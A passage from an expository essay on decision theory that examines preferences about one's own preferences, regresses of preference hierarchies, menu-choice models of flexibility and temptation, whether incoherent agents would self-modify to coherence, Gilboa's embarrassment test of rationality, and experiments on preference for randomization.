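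The two attitudes can still affect each other. Suppose he raises his estimate of the chance that he will prefer abstaining tonight from 10 to 20 percent. Abstaining then has a desirability of about 6.5 and smoking about 5.9, so he now prefers to abstain, although the desirabilities of the four evenings have not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general rule that if you like X better when Y is also true, X becomes more desirable as Y becomes more likely given X. For the smoker, abstaining has become better news about what sort of person he is. Decision theorists who think we should judge an act by what it causes, not by what it reveals, would reject this reason for abstaining. Several have used Jeffrey's propositions to develop rules that judge acts by what they cause.

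### Is it inconsistent to want different desires?

A commenter in an online discussion of expected utility claimed that a desire to change one's desires reflects an inconsistency, so anyone who wants to be consistent should want not to have it. The smoker is a counterexample, because he maximises desirability and breaks none of Jeffrey's axioms.

The claim may confuse coherence with a kind of inner harmony. In 1993 the philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "rational integration" for a fit between a person's preferences and her preferences about them. The smoker lacks this fit, and his life might be more pleasant if he had it, but no coherence theorem requires it. Another participant in the discussion replied that an inconsistent person who wants to be consistent *should* want different desires. A traveller who noticed that her preferences were circular might well wish to lose one of them,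 but that wish would be a response to the inconsistency and not a further case of it.

A better argument that a rational person has to approve of his preferences is that they make him more likely to do what he prefers. Suppose the smoker cares only about what he does, and values smoking at 6 and abstaining at 5. If he acts on his preference nine times out of ten, preferring to smoke is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9 to him and preferring to abstain is worth 5.1, so he should be glad that he prefers to smoke.

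This argument is sound for someone who values preferences only for the acts they lead to. It doesn't apply to Frankfurt's doctor, who would learn something from the craving even if he never acted on it, or to the smoker in the table, who likes an evening of contented abstinence best. So whether a meta-preference makes sense can depend on which outcomes are listed. The smoker's wish to be different looks like a mistake if the only outcomes are "he smokes" and "he abstains", but it is reasonable when all four outcomes are listed.

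### Why the list never closes

The smoker needed only four outcomes because he cared about only one of his preferences. Suppose instead that an agent cares about all of her preferences, including her preferences about preferences. A final outcome, as Gustafsson defines it, must capture everything she cares about, so each outcome would have to specify her whole ranking.

Three outcomes, a, b and c, have six strict rankings. If each outcome must also specify which of these rankings a person holds, there are 3 × 6 = 18 outcomes, such as "a, while preferring b to c and c to a". She also has preferences among these 18, which have 18! (about 6.4 quadrillion) strict rankings. None of the 18 outcomes specifies which of those new rankings she holds. Adding that information would make the list of outcomes longer, and the longer list would have even more rankings.

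No finite list avoids this. A list of n outcomes has n! strict rankings, and n! is greater than n whenever n is at least 3, so the list can't contain a different outcome for every ranking of itself. (A list of two outcomes has two strict rankings, so it could close, but only if the outcomes differed in nothing except which of them the agent prefers.)

An infinite list doesn't help either. Suppose each outcome x specifies one ranking, R(x), of the whole list, with ties allowed. Pick any outcome z and build a new ranking by comparing every other outcome x with z. If R(x) places x above z, make them tie. Otherwise, place x above z. (All the outcomes above z tie with one another.) For every x other than z, the new ranking disagrees with R(x) about x and z, so only z could specify it. Build a second ranking the same way, with "below" in place of "above". Again, only z could specify it. But the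 two rankings are different and z specifies only one, so there is always a ranking that no outcome on the list specifies. This argument is related to Georg Cantor's proof that every set has more subsets than members.

Both arguments assume that the agent might hold any ranking at all and that every ranking needs its own outcome. They rule out a complete list of outcomes for an agent who might have any preferences and cares about all of them, so a theorist has to give up either the complete list or one of the assumptions. They don't show that the smoker, or anyone else with an ordinary meta-preference, is incoherent.

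### Keeping the levels apart

One option, which Sen took, is to let each ranking cover only the level below. The outcomes a, b and c stay as they are, and a meta-ranking orders their six strict rankings. There are 6! = 720 strict meta-rankings, and a theorist could add another level to show which of these the agent would like to hold.

Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, gives a detailed model with two levels. At first, the agent has no preferences between outcomes for their own sake, and cares only about what she willingly gives up for what. An act of choosing is a pair (x, A), where A is a menu and x is the option she takes from it. Ji's axioms imply that the value of this act is

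V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v represents the preferences that the agent thinks she should ideally have, and r(A) is an option on the menu that she uses as a standard of comparison.

Suppose a drinker thinks that ideally he would prefer coffee to beer, so v(coffee) = 1 and v(beer) = 0. If he judges his choice against the best option on the menu, choosing coffee over beer has a value of 0 and choosing beer over coffee has a value of −1, so he can feel guilt but not pride. If he judges it against the worst option, the values are 1 and 0, so he can feel pride but not guilt. Under either standard, taking beer when there is nothing else has a value of 0, because he gives nothing up. If he feels only guilt and might choose beer over coffee, he would do better with a menu of beer alone than with a menu of both.

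Ji's model is precise, but it changes what a meta-preference is about. In Ji's sense, preferring a preference means preferring to behave as if one had it. A smoker who turns down a cigarette but craves it all evening has behaved as if he preferred abstaining. That satisfies his meta-preference in Ji's sense, but Frankfurt's addict wants more than to behave this way.

Separating the levels also makes it hard to compare things across them. The smoker might gladly give up his summer holiday to be rid of his craving, or he might prefer to keep the holiday and live with the craving. Either attitude compares an ordinary outcome with a preference, and a ranking that covers only one level can't include that comparison. Ji later adds preferences over outcomes, so that the agent can weigh a result against the act of choosing it. But Ji also expects the difficulty to recur at higher levels. A planner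 who knew both what people want and how they feel about choosing it would still have higher-order preferences of her own, which could influence her policies.

### Hierarchies that close

Economists who study games have faced a similar regress, and they have found ways to complete it. Epstein and Wang (1996), in *"Beliefs about Beliefs" without Probabilities*, consider two players who are each uncertain about some basic facts, such as what the other will do. Call the set of possible basic facts Ω. Acts are as in Savage's theory, with payoffs between 0 and 1 as the consequences. To predict what her opponent will do, a player needs to know how he ranks acts that depend on Ω, so his preferences become part of what she is uncertain about. He is uncertain about hers in the same way, and she needs to take that into account too. If P(S) is the set of preferences that a player might have over acts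 that depend on S, the states grow as follows:

S₀ = Ω, and Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ × P(Sₙ₋₁).

Epstein and Wang point out that the hierarchy can also describe one person who is unsure of her own preferences. She doesn't know how things are in the world, how she feels about that uncertainty, or how she feels about those feelings. Epstein and Wang look for a set T of "types", each describing her preferences at every level, that matches P(Ω × T) one to one. There would then be exactly one type for every preference she might have about the basic facts and her own type.

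If P contained every possible ranking, this would be impossible by the counting argument. Epstein and Wang therefore restrict P with four conditions. Each act must be exactly as good as some sure payoff, and an act that pays at least as much as another in every state must be at least as good. The other two are regularity conditions. They require, roughly, that simple acts, which have only finitely many different payoffs, can approximate more complicated acts as closely as we like in the agent's ranking.

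Regularity works much like continuity does for ordinary functions. There are more functions from real numbers to real numbers than there are real numbers. But if a function is continuous, its values at the fractions determine all its other values, so there are only as many continuous functions as real numbers. In the same way, a regular agent's values for a limited class of simple acts determine her whole ranking. None of the four conditions requires independence or the sure-thing principle, so an agent with Ellsberg's preferences can satisfy all four.

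*Subjective expected utility in games* (Di Tillio, 2008) assumes much less about preferences. They must be transitive, and each act must be at least as good as itself, but they can have gaps. The trade-off is that there can be only finitely many outcomes and basic states. The number of possible preferences grows quickly even in the smallest case. With one person, one basic state and two outcomes, x and y, she might prefer x, prefer y, be indifferent, or have a gap. An act that depends on which of these four is true can assign x or y to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 acts, which can be strictly ranked in more than 20 trillion ways.

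Di Tillio nevertheless proves that the hierarchy closes if each act can depend on only finitely many levels. There are still infinitely many such acts, but we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, so there are no more preferences over them than there are hierarchies.

This limit excludes some facts that matter for coherence, such as whether a person's preferences are complete or satisfy Savage's axioms. These facts depend on every level of the hierarchy at once, so no act in the basic model can depend on them. Di Tillio extends preferences to cover such facts in certain cases, but says that the closure results would fail if the original model included a richer class of events. So an agent who wants her own preferences to be coherent has a meta-preference about the kind of fact that Di Tillio had to leave out to make the hierarchy close.

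Ganguli and Heifetz (2012), in *Universal interactive preferences*, keep a richer class of events and still relax Epstein and Wang's conditions. They assume only that a list of continuous valuations, possibly infinite, determines the agent's preferences. The person who compares survival first and candy bars second meets this condition, although her preferences are not continuous. Ganguli and Heifetz collect every hierarchy that occurs in some model and show that the collection is itself a model. They have to start from existing models because a hierarchy can make sense at every finite level and still not belong to any model, as Heifetz and Dov Samet showed in 1999 for hierarchies of beliefs.

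These results show that a theory can describe an agent's preferences about facts that include her own preferences without paradox. But they don't put those preferences among the *outcomes*. Epstein and Wang treat what the agent prefers as part of the state, like the weather. She can bet on whether she will want a cigarette tonight, but a payoff of 0.7 counts the same whether or not she has the preferences she would like to have. To represent the smoker's wish, a theorist would have to decide in advance how much a craving lowers his payoff and include that in the numbers. The hierarchy therefore models uncertainty about what you want better than it models wanting to want something else.

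### Only what the agent can think of

Jeffrey's theory lets the smoker care directly about his own preferences. The algebra can contain "I prefer smoking", "I would prefer to prefer abstaining" and as many further levels as he can follow. The counting argument still shows that the algebra can't contain a separate proposition for every possible ranking of its own members. This limit matters only if the agent has to consider all of those rankings, which nobody could do.

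Some philosophers defend this approach, which they call subjective naturalism and which treats an agent as part of the physical world. They require a framework to be rich and austere. A rich framework contains every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about her own choices, beliefs and preferences. An austere framework leaves out anything she is certain can't happen. They argue that Savage's framework isn't rich, because it separates the agent's acts from the events she has beliefs about, and isn't austere, because it requires her to rank impossible acts. They think Jeffrey and Bolker's framework is both rich and austere.

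One critic replied that we could make Savage's framework rich too by stretching the meanings of "state", "act" and "consequence", since a consequence can be anything. The critic also thought that Jeffrey and Bolker require more from the agent than a simple ranking, because the things she ranks already have a logical structure. This seems fair, and Bolker's theorem also requires that she can always divide a proposition further. No actual person entertains endlessly finer propositions about whether she smokes tonight. Four cases were enough for the smoker's numbers, but deriving such numbers from his preferences by Bolker's method takes infinitely many.

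Jeffrey's axioms also don't connect the proposition "I prefer smoking" with the agent's actual ranking. A man could rank smoking above abstaining, be almost certain that he doesn't, and still satisfy every axiom. We would need to add a condition about self-knowledge to rule this out.

Another critic questioned what an agent can "meaningfully consider", using an imagined experiment that lasts seven days. Each day you choose between two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then you forget your choice. Chance decides where the money is on the first day. On every later day, the experimenter puts it in the envelope you didn't choose the day before. You have no way to randomise, so you choose the same envelope every time. The critic argued that no probability is right for "the money is in envelope 1 today". If you think it is one half, you expect to win $350 over the week, but you can win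 only on the first day. If you think envelope 2 is more likely, you will choose that one, and the money will nearly always be in envelope 1. The critic concluded that the sentence feels meaningful but doesn't describe a definite event, so it doesn't belong in the algebra. If that is right, "I prefer smoking today" might not belong there either.

The defenders answered that the agent will have some degree of belief about the envelopes, and that richness only requires the framework to include that degree of belief. Jeffrey's theory can give a better answer because it uses the probability of finding the money *given* your choice. If today is equally likely to be any of the seven days, your chance of choosing correctly is 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, whichever envelope you choose. Over the week, you therefore expect to win 7 × $100/14 = $50, which is correct. You can also believe that the money is equally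 likely to be in either envelope, as long as you don't yet know which one you will choose. The critic rejects treating today as equally likely to be any of the seven days, but doing so causes no harm in this example.

Austerity, the defenders' proposal to leave out every proposition with a probability of zero, causes more trouble for meta-preferences. A third critic objected that something can have a probability of zero and still be possible, as when a physical constant could take any value in a continuous range. Suppose the smoker is lighting a cigarette and is certain that he prefers smoking. The proposition "I now prefer abstaining", which he wishes were true, then has a probability of zero. Austerity removes it from the algebra, and Jeffrey's formula couldn't give it a desirability anyway without dividing by zero. Frankfurt's addict is in the same position, since he has no doubt about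 what he craves.

Defenders of austerity can treat some thoughts about what might have been, such as "I should have chosen the other room", as useful only for the lesson they hold about similar choices in future. The smoker's wish could also be about the future, and the table avoided the problem by using a preference he might have tonight. But this doesn't work for a man who is certain his craving will never leave him and still wishes he didn't have it. To represent his wish, a theorist has to either give up austerity or extend the algebra to cover what might have been, as Stefánsson and Bradley did for someone who could have had a million for certain.

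## Does coherence survive when an agent can shape its later preferences?

Someone who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes can act on that wish by leaving his money at home or paying a friend to keep the packet until morning. The amount he will pay for such help is evidence of how he regards a preference he expects to have later, and we can observe that amount without asking him.

Economists study this evidence through preferences over menus. The agent picks a menu now and an option from it later, like someone who books a restaurant in the morning and orders at lunchtime. Suppose she cares only about what she eats and knows what she will want. A menu A is then exactly as good as the best dish on it:

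V(A) = max u(x), taken over every dish x in A.

By this formula, removing a dish never improves a menu. If only the final dish counts, someone who pays a restaurant $5 to stop offering her burgers and then orders a salad seems to have wasted her money, since she could have ordered the salad anyway. So does someone who pays $5 extra for a restaurant with both fish and chicken and then orders fish, since she could have had the fish without paying extra.

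### Keeping options open

The second payment is easier to defend. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who like to keep their options open because they aren't sure what they will want.

Suppose a diner has to book a table months ahead. She thinks she is equally likely to be in the mood for fish or for chicken when the evening comes, and the dishes have these utilities for her:

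| Dish | In the mood for fish | In the mood for chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 2 |
| Chicken | 4 | 8 |

A restaurant that serves only fish is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 to her, and one that serves only chicken is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 8 = 6. At a restaurant with both, she can order whichever she turns out to want, so it is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9. She should be willing to give up anything worth less than 3 to keep both dishes available. Giving something up for this is not wasteful even though she will eat only one dish, just as buying insurance is not wasteful if the house doesn't burn down.

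Kreps's theorem covers menus drawn from a finite list of options. Her ranking of menus must be complete and transitive, and a menu must be at least as good as any shorter menu it contains. The last condition is that if adding some dishes to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a longer version of the same menu doesn't improve that either. A ranking meets these conditions if and only if some set S of "subjective states", and some utilities U, represent it by

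V(A) = Σ max U(x, s),

where the sum runs over the states s in S, and the maximum is over the dishes x in A. Each state stands for a set of tastes that she might have at dinner. (The utilities already include the probabilities of the states.)

We don't have to list her possible moods in advance, because the theorem derives them from her ranking. She can still be incoherent. Suppose chicken adds nothing to a menu of fish, but improves a menu of fish and beef. The first judgement implies that she expects never to want chicken more than fish, so she has no reason to value adding chicken when the menu also includes beef.

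### Removing a temptation

Someone who pays to remove a burger breaks Kreps's second condition, since she prefers the shorter menu to the longer one that contains it. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) replaces that condition with Set Betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the combined menu A ∪ B must be no better than A and no worse than B. An agent who feels no temptation would find the combined menu as good as A, but Set Betweenness also allows the dishes from B to make it worse.

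Three more conditions are familiar from von Neumann and Morgenstern: a complete and transitive ranking, continuity and independence. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that an agent satisfies all four if and only if two utility functions, u and v, represent its ranking of menus by

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where both maxima are over the options in A. The function u gives the value of each option when there is nothing else on the menu. The function v measures how tempting it is.

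Say that a salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 4 and v = 5.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Salad and burger | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Burger only | 9 | 5 | 4 |

At lunchtime she picks the option with the highest u + v, so she eats the salad even when she could have the burger. But resisting the burger lowers the menu's value to her by 5, the difference in temptation between the two dishes. She would therefore give up anything worth less than 5 to have the burger removed, even though she would never have ordered it. If the burger were more tempting, with v = 7, she would give in and eat it, because 4 + 7 is more than 10. The longer menu would then be worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as a menu with only the burger.

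Gul and Pesendorfer derive Set Betweenness from a more detailed ranking, in which the agent compares pairs consisting of a menu and the option she takes from it. "Salad, with nothing else on offer" and "salad, having resisted a burger" are different items in this ranking. This seems similar to the redescription that made Sen's polite dinner guest coherent, and including the whole menu in every outcome would normally make coherence trivial. They avoid this by limiting how the menu can matter. Adding dishes to a menu never makes it better to choose the same dish, and makes it worse only if one of the added dishes is more tempting than everything already there. If a burger tempts someone who is eating salad, the salad can't also tempt her when she is eating the burger, so a person who found each dish spoiled by the presence of the other would be incoherent by these standards.

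Gul and Pesendorfer also claim that the diner's preferences never change. An older approach, which they trace to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, treats her as two people, a morning self who wants salad and a lunchtime self who wants a burger. Removing the burger then helps one self at the expense of the other, so it isn't clearly an improvement. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, she has a single ranking that already takes the craving into account, and she is better off without the burger. They acknowledge that the two accounts predict the same behaviour for someone who always gives in. We therefore can't tell from such a diner's choices whether she has changed her mind by lunchtime or merely has a craving, and asking her might not settle it either.

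### Menus of lotteries

Gul and Pesendorfer can state an independence condition because the options on their menus are lotteries. To mix two menus, we mix every option on one with every option on the other. Suppose soup has u = 6 and v = 0. An even mixture of "salad and burger" with "soup only" is a menu of two coin tosses, one between salad and soup and the other between burger and soup. The first has the higher u + v, at 8, and the second has the higher v, at 2.5. The mixed menu is therefore worth 8 − 2.5 = 5.5, halfway between the values of the two original menus, 5 and 6.

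This condition is demanding because it assumes that a half chance of a burger is half as tempting as a burger. Gul and Pesendorfer also point out that it requires her not to care whether the coin lands before or after she orders, but the buyer who wants to start building her laboratory today would care about that timing.

Lotteries also solve a problem in Kreps's theorem. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives an example in which an agent's ranking of menus doesn't determine which tastes the agent expects to have. Two diners, whom we can call Nora and Ruth, each expect to be in one of three moods.

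| Dish | Nora's three moods | Ruth's three moods |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Chicken | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Beef | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

By Kreps's formula, menus with one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 to Nora and 3, 5 and 6 to Ruth. Both therefore rank menus the same way, by length alone, with longer menus better. But they expect different later preferences. Nora expects to have one favourite and not to care which of the other two dishes she gets, while Ruth expects to have a definite second choice.

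Now offer them a menu with two items, fish and a coin toss between chicken and beef. It is worth 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5 to Nora and 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5 to Ruth. If we add a coin toss between fish and chicken, Nora gains nothing, but Ruth would choose the new toss in her second mood, and the menu is now worth 5 to her. So their rankings differ once menus can contain lotteries. (We have to assume that each of them will be an expected-utility maximiser at dinner, whatever her mood.)

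Dekel and colleagues show that the set of possible tastes is essentially unique, assuming only that the agent ranks menus continuously, prefers some menus to others, and satisfies a condition they call Indifference to Randomization. Under this condition, letting the agent toss coins to choose between the items on a menu makes the menu neither better nor worse.

If the ranking also satisfies independence, the value of a menu is a sum like Kreps's, except that some terms can be negative. (With infinitely many possible tastes, the sum becomes an integral.) Each term corresponds to a possible later taste, and it is positive if the agent wants to be able to satisfy that taste and negative if she would rather not be able to. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula is the case with one positive term, for u + v, and one negative term, for v. The signs are unique too, so a theorist can infer from an agent's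 ranking of menus which of her possible later preferences she welcomes.

Allowing several negative terms accommodates people whose preferences violate Set Betweenness. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who might crave something sweet or something salty. Suppose a healthy snack is worth 10 on its own, and adding a sweet or a salty snack lowers the menu's value by 3 each. A menu of the healthy snack and either tempting one is then worth 7. A menu of all three is worth 4, because she has two temptations to resist. The combined menu is worse than either of the two menus it combines, which Set Betweenness forbids. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation could build up like this, and say they excluded it to stay close to the standard theory. In the later *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that Set Betweenness leaves out plausible kinds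 of temptation.

| Agent | Kreps | Gul and Pesendorfer | Dekel and colleagues (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays to keep both fish and chicken available | Coherent | Incoherent | Coherent |
| Pays to remove a burger | Incoherent | Coherent | Coherent |
| Finds two temptations worse than either alone | Incoherent | Incoherent | Coherent |
| Prefers a menu with a coin toss added | Not covered | Incoherent | Incoherent |

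Theorems from 2001 include both lotteries and attitudes to one's own preferences, the two things that a coherence theorem supposedly has to exclude. But the last row of the table shows a limit, which is that these theorems allow lotteries as options but give no value to the toss itself. Machina's mother violates Indifference to Randomization because she would like a menu of "Abigail gets the treat" and "Benjamin gets the treat" better if it also included a fair toss between them.

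An agent can also rank menus coherently but wrongly predict what she will choose from them. A diner could satisfy all of Kreps's conditions, pay every week to eat at a restaurant that serves chicken, and order fish every time. The economists Ahn and Sarver combine data on which menus people choose with data on what they later choose from them. They prove one theorem about when the two match, meaning that the agent correctly predicts her own choices, and another about when she has completely overlooked tastes that she turns out to have.

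Someone's choices between menus also show only part of what she thinks about her own cravings. If a restaurant serves only salad, Gul and Pesendorfer's diner is no worse off for being tempted by burgers. But Frankfurt's addict might hate his craving even on an island without drugs. To find out whether he does, we would have to offer him a pill that removes the craving.

### Would an incoherent agent choose coherence?

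An agent that could take such pills, or rewrite its own code, could choose its later preferences directly. It would have to make this choice with the preferences it has now, so we can ask whether an incoherent agent would use this power to become coherent.

Coherence seems to survive for some agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose the woman with the Fabergé egg can exchange it for the wedding album, and then exchange the album for the egg and a dollar. She has no preference between the egg and the album, and she never trades without one, so she keeps the egg and misses the dollar. If she had rewritten her preferences to rank the album above the egg but below the egg with a dollar, she would have made both trades and ended up with the egg and a dollar, which she already preferred to the egg alone. Wentworth and Lorell argue more generally in *Why Not Subagents?* that a system with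 incomplete preferences can do strictly better by its original standards if it modifies itself to have more complete ones.

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objected that this happens only because the agent follows a short-sighted rule of refusing any trade that is worse by one of its considerations. The woman with the egg could look two trades ahead instead. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives several theorems to support the view that agents with incomplete preferences needn't choose dominated strategies. She can therefore get the dollar either by rewriting her preferences or by planning better.

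Cyclic preferences are harder, because it is less clear which standards to judge by. Grace thinks that conflicting preferences give an agent a reason to change, and has also asked whether an incoherent agent has more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

Her doubt starts from the ordinary money pump. The recruit lost $60 by trading in a circle among three contracts, but she considered each exchange an improvement, even after the fee. If losing $60 is equivalent to three improvements, why should she reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements?

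Grace extends the point with an agent that is always indifferent between one more apple and one more dollar, and also between one more apple and two more dollars. It can swap $1 for an apple and the apple for $2, or make the swaps in reverse and lose $1, and it is indifferent at every step. By repeating these swaps, it can get from any amount of money to any other. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to it, the loaf is worth one apple and also two. The agent's preferences then seem to imply that everything is as good as everything else, much as anything follows from a contradiction in logic. Becoming more coherent and becoming less coherent would both be improvements by its standards.

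This argument uses transitivity to conclude from the separate swaps that the agent values everything equally. An agent with these preferences violates transitivity, so we can't assume that it accepts the conclusion. Grace herself notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything. The recruit prefers contract A to contract A with $60 less when she compares them directly, but her preferences don't include the claim that three improvements must add up to an improvement.

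So she has a reason to avoid going around the loop, but that reason doesn't determine how she should change her preferences. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and reversing any one of these preferences would make her coherent. Suppose she can take one of three pills.

| Pill | New ranking | Contract she would then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse "C over A" | A ≻ B ≻ C | A |
| Reverse "A over B" | B ≻ C ≻ A | B |
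| Reverse "B over C" | C ≻ A ≻ B | C |

If she judges the pills only by the contracts they lead to, she prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Her preferences between reforms then form the same cycle as her preferences between contracts. Someone selling the pills could charge her a fee for every exchange until she swallowed one. The first pill is still better by her own standards than losing $60 and keeping A, so she has a reason to take a pill but no coherent way to choose which one.

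### When a loss leads to change

Even a real loss may not change the agent that suffers it. AI Impacts lists four conditions that something like the following has to meet before the prospect of loss makes an agent more coherent:

- The agent can detect the incoherence, which may be hard if it depends on how many preferences fit together.
- The realistic chance of losing something is large enough for the agent to treat the problem as a priority.
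- The loss motivates it to become coherent, instead of leading it to conclude that losing money must be good.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

The recruit can detect her cycle by counting her money. But if she never meets another dean like this one, the second condition fails, and if she is an ordinary human, the fourth may fail too. AI Impacts concludes that there is generally some incentive to become coherent, but that it may often be too weak to matter. (An agent's creators could also make the change. In that case, they might just want it to share their preferences, and coherence would be a by-product.)

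The third condition depends on why the preferences are incoherent. In a discussion of Grace's question, a commenter imagined someone choosing among five lovely plates, the same five with ten ugly plates added, and five acceptable plates. She prefers the mixed set to the lovely plates alone because the ugly ones are free and she can use them as spares. She prefers the acceptable plates to the mixed set because their average quality is higher, and she prefers the lovely plates to the acceptable ones, which completes a cycle. She reasonably wants both more plates and a nicer collection, but different comparisons draw her attention to different wants. If she paid to go around the loop, she would have the same plates and less money, which serves neither want, so she can want to stop without first deciding which comparison was wrong.

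An agent with full control over its preferences could also remove the conflict by coming to enjoy losing money. Losing money would then be like buying a ticket to a show, and the agent's behaviour would be perfectly coherent. In this way, an agent could apply Shah's construction to itself. AI Impacts considers it more plausible that a reformed agent would stay close to where it started. An agent that didn't mind trading a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones would probably settle on twelve, and wouldn't acquire a wish to ride a dolphin. There is good reason to expect this from an agent that edits itself deliberately, because it chooses the edit using its current preferences, and an agent that now wants balls has no reason to start wanting dolphins.

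### An agent that wants to keep its cycle

The same reasoning can keep an incoherent agent from reforming. Suppose the recruit has thought about her three preferences and endorses each of them. She still values a step in rank above $500, and $1,000 above two steps. She thinks giving up any of these preferences would be a mistake, and she would pay up to $100 to avoid it.

In the Upfront Money Pump, she pays the dean $20 to keep contract A and hear no more offers. She could keep A for free by taking the first pill, but that would mean giving up one of her judgements, and she would rather lose the $20. By her own standards, the $20 is worth paying, so losing it gives her no reason to become coherent.

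Like the diner who pays to get rid of the burger, the recruit pays to shrink a menu because of what she expects to want later. The payment alone doesn't make either of them incoherent. They differ in how they rank menus with a single item. The diner prefers a menu of salad to a menu of burger, which a utility function can represent. The recruit prefers a menu of A to a menu of B, B to C, and C to A, and no utility function can represent that cycle. Because she wants to keep the cycle, the money pump may fail to give her a reason to change, but her preferences are still incoherent.

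Whether it fails depends on how often the dean comes back. If the visits are weekly, her judgements will have cost her more than $100 by the sixth week, and if she expects this she should take a pill. If she would pay any amount to keep her judgements, no series of losses could justify changing them, just as no candy bar could justify a risk of death to the person with lexicographic preferences. A better solution might be a pill that wears off. She could prefer A to both B and C for one afternoon, send the dean away with nothing, and get her old preferences back in the evening.

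So we can't use the argument from loss to decide whether she should become coherent until we know how much she cares about keeping her preferences, which is a meta-preference. A theorist who excluded it from the outcomes would tell her she was wasting $20.

### Embarrassment as a test

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa makes a meta-preference part of the definition of rationality. Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, counts behaviour as rational for a person if she doesn't wish to change it once someone has explained it to her. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, puts the test in terms of feelings, and asks whether the explanation makes her uneasy or embarrassed. (He credits the word "embarrassed" to Tversky.)

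The explanation can't include new facts. Someone who loses a sensible bet may regret it, but that doesn't make her irrational. The explanation also can't rely on an analysis that the person couldn't have done herself. Few people are embarrassed that they don't play chess the best possible way, because no one can work out what that is. Gilboa has taught many classes in which students changed their answers when he described the same choice in different words, and none of them tried to defend the change. He therefore guesses that being swayed by the wording is irrational for most people.

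On this test, the axioms apply only to people who would rather not violate them. The recruit's preferences are irrational for her if she is embarrassed when someone shows her the loop, and rational if she says she has considered it and stands by her three judgements. If she is embarrassed about the $20 but still doesn't want to change, Gilboa's two versions give different answers. Her preferences still aren't coherent in the sense of any theorem, but under this test she decides whether that matters.

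One objection is that the test favors people who don't understand the argument against their choices. Gilboa gives an example in which two people both make the choices that Allais described, and a decision theorist explains the independence axiom to them. By this test, the person who understands the axiom and wants to change her answer was irrational, while the person who can't follow the explanation was rational. A commenter on Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, complained that this makes stubborn people more rational than thoughtful ones.

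A reply on the same page, apparently by Gilboa, admits that the definition is odd and says its purpose is to help decision theorists in their discussions. The papers develop this defence by arguing that when people violate an axiom, theorists can either teach them the axiom or change the theory. Teaching helps people who are embarrassed once they understand the analysis, because they will then make choices they themselves consider better. People who aren't embarrassed will keep behaving the same way, so a theory that calls their behaviour irrational won't be much use.

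This is a good defence of the test as a guide to what to teach, but a weaker one of the test as an account of rationality, since someone who doesn't follow the explanation hasn't approved of anything. The test would work better if applied only to people who can repeat the argument in their own words, though someone would then have to judge whether they had understood it. Gilboa also introduces a stricter notion, developed with several colleagues. A decision is objectively rational if one could convince any reasonable person that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince the person who made it that it is wrong. The recruit's preferences might be subjectively rational, but they are unlikely to be objectively rational.

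Gilboa accepts that his definition is hard to apply to organisations, animals and computer programs, because we can't easily tell whether they feel regret. With people, we can explain the axioms and see how they react. Many theorists regard transitivity as more basic than independence, but Gilboa thinks we need experiments to find out whether people are more embarrassed to violate transitivity. He thinks the answer may vary with their education, profession and culture.

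## Do people value randomness or hold preferences about their preferences?

Gilboa wanted experiments on which axioms people are embarrassed to violate, and researchers have run some that come close. They have also looked for people like Machina's mother, who prefers a fair toss, and the diner who pays to be rid of a burger she wouldn't order. The findings describe people and do not settle what rationality requires, just as common mistakes in long division are no reason to change its rules. But in a coherence argument the agent is judged by its own standards, and experiments can give evidence of what those standards are.

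A person who makes a strange choice might care about something that the experimenter left off the list of outcomes, or she might have misread the question, made a slip, or not known what she wanted. Redescribing the outcomes to include the missing item is right only if she cares about it.

### Different answers to the same question

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015; final journal version 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of lotteries. In one pair, the first lottery had a 75% chance of paying 38 tokens and otherwise paid 77, while the second paid 16 or 94 tokens with equal chances. A token was worth five cents. Each of ten questions came up several times, with other questions in between. Later, seven of them came up three times in a row, and the students knew this would happen. Each student was paid for one round,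 picked at random from both parts.

When the repetitions were far apart, 90 percent of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. Even when the repetitions came in a row, 71 percent did so, which a change of mood is less likely to explain.

Because only one round counts, a student who answers A, then B, then A has in effect entered a draw with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B. An expected-utility maximiser gains nothing from this, because the draw is worth 2/3 of the utility of A plus 1/3 of the utility of B, which can't be more than the utility of the better option. She might still vary her answers if she were exactly indifferent between A and B.

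Indifference doesn't explain why some students paid for a coin toss, though. Once per question, they could pay one token to have the computer choose between the lotteries by tossing a fair coin. An indifferent student could have picked either lottery and saved the token, but 29 percent paid for the toss at least once. If the only outcomes are amounts of money, they wasted five cents each time. We could make their preferences coherent by treating "lottery A, which the coin gave me" and "lottery A, which I picked" as different outcomes, and supposing that they preferred not to pick.

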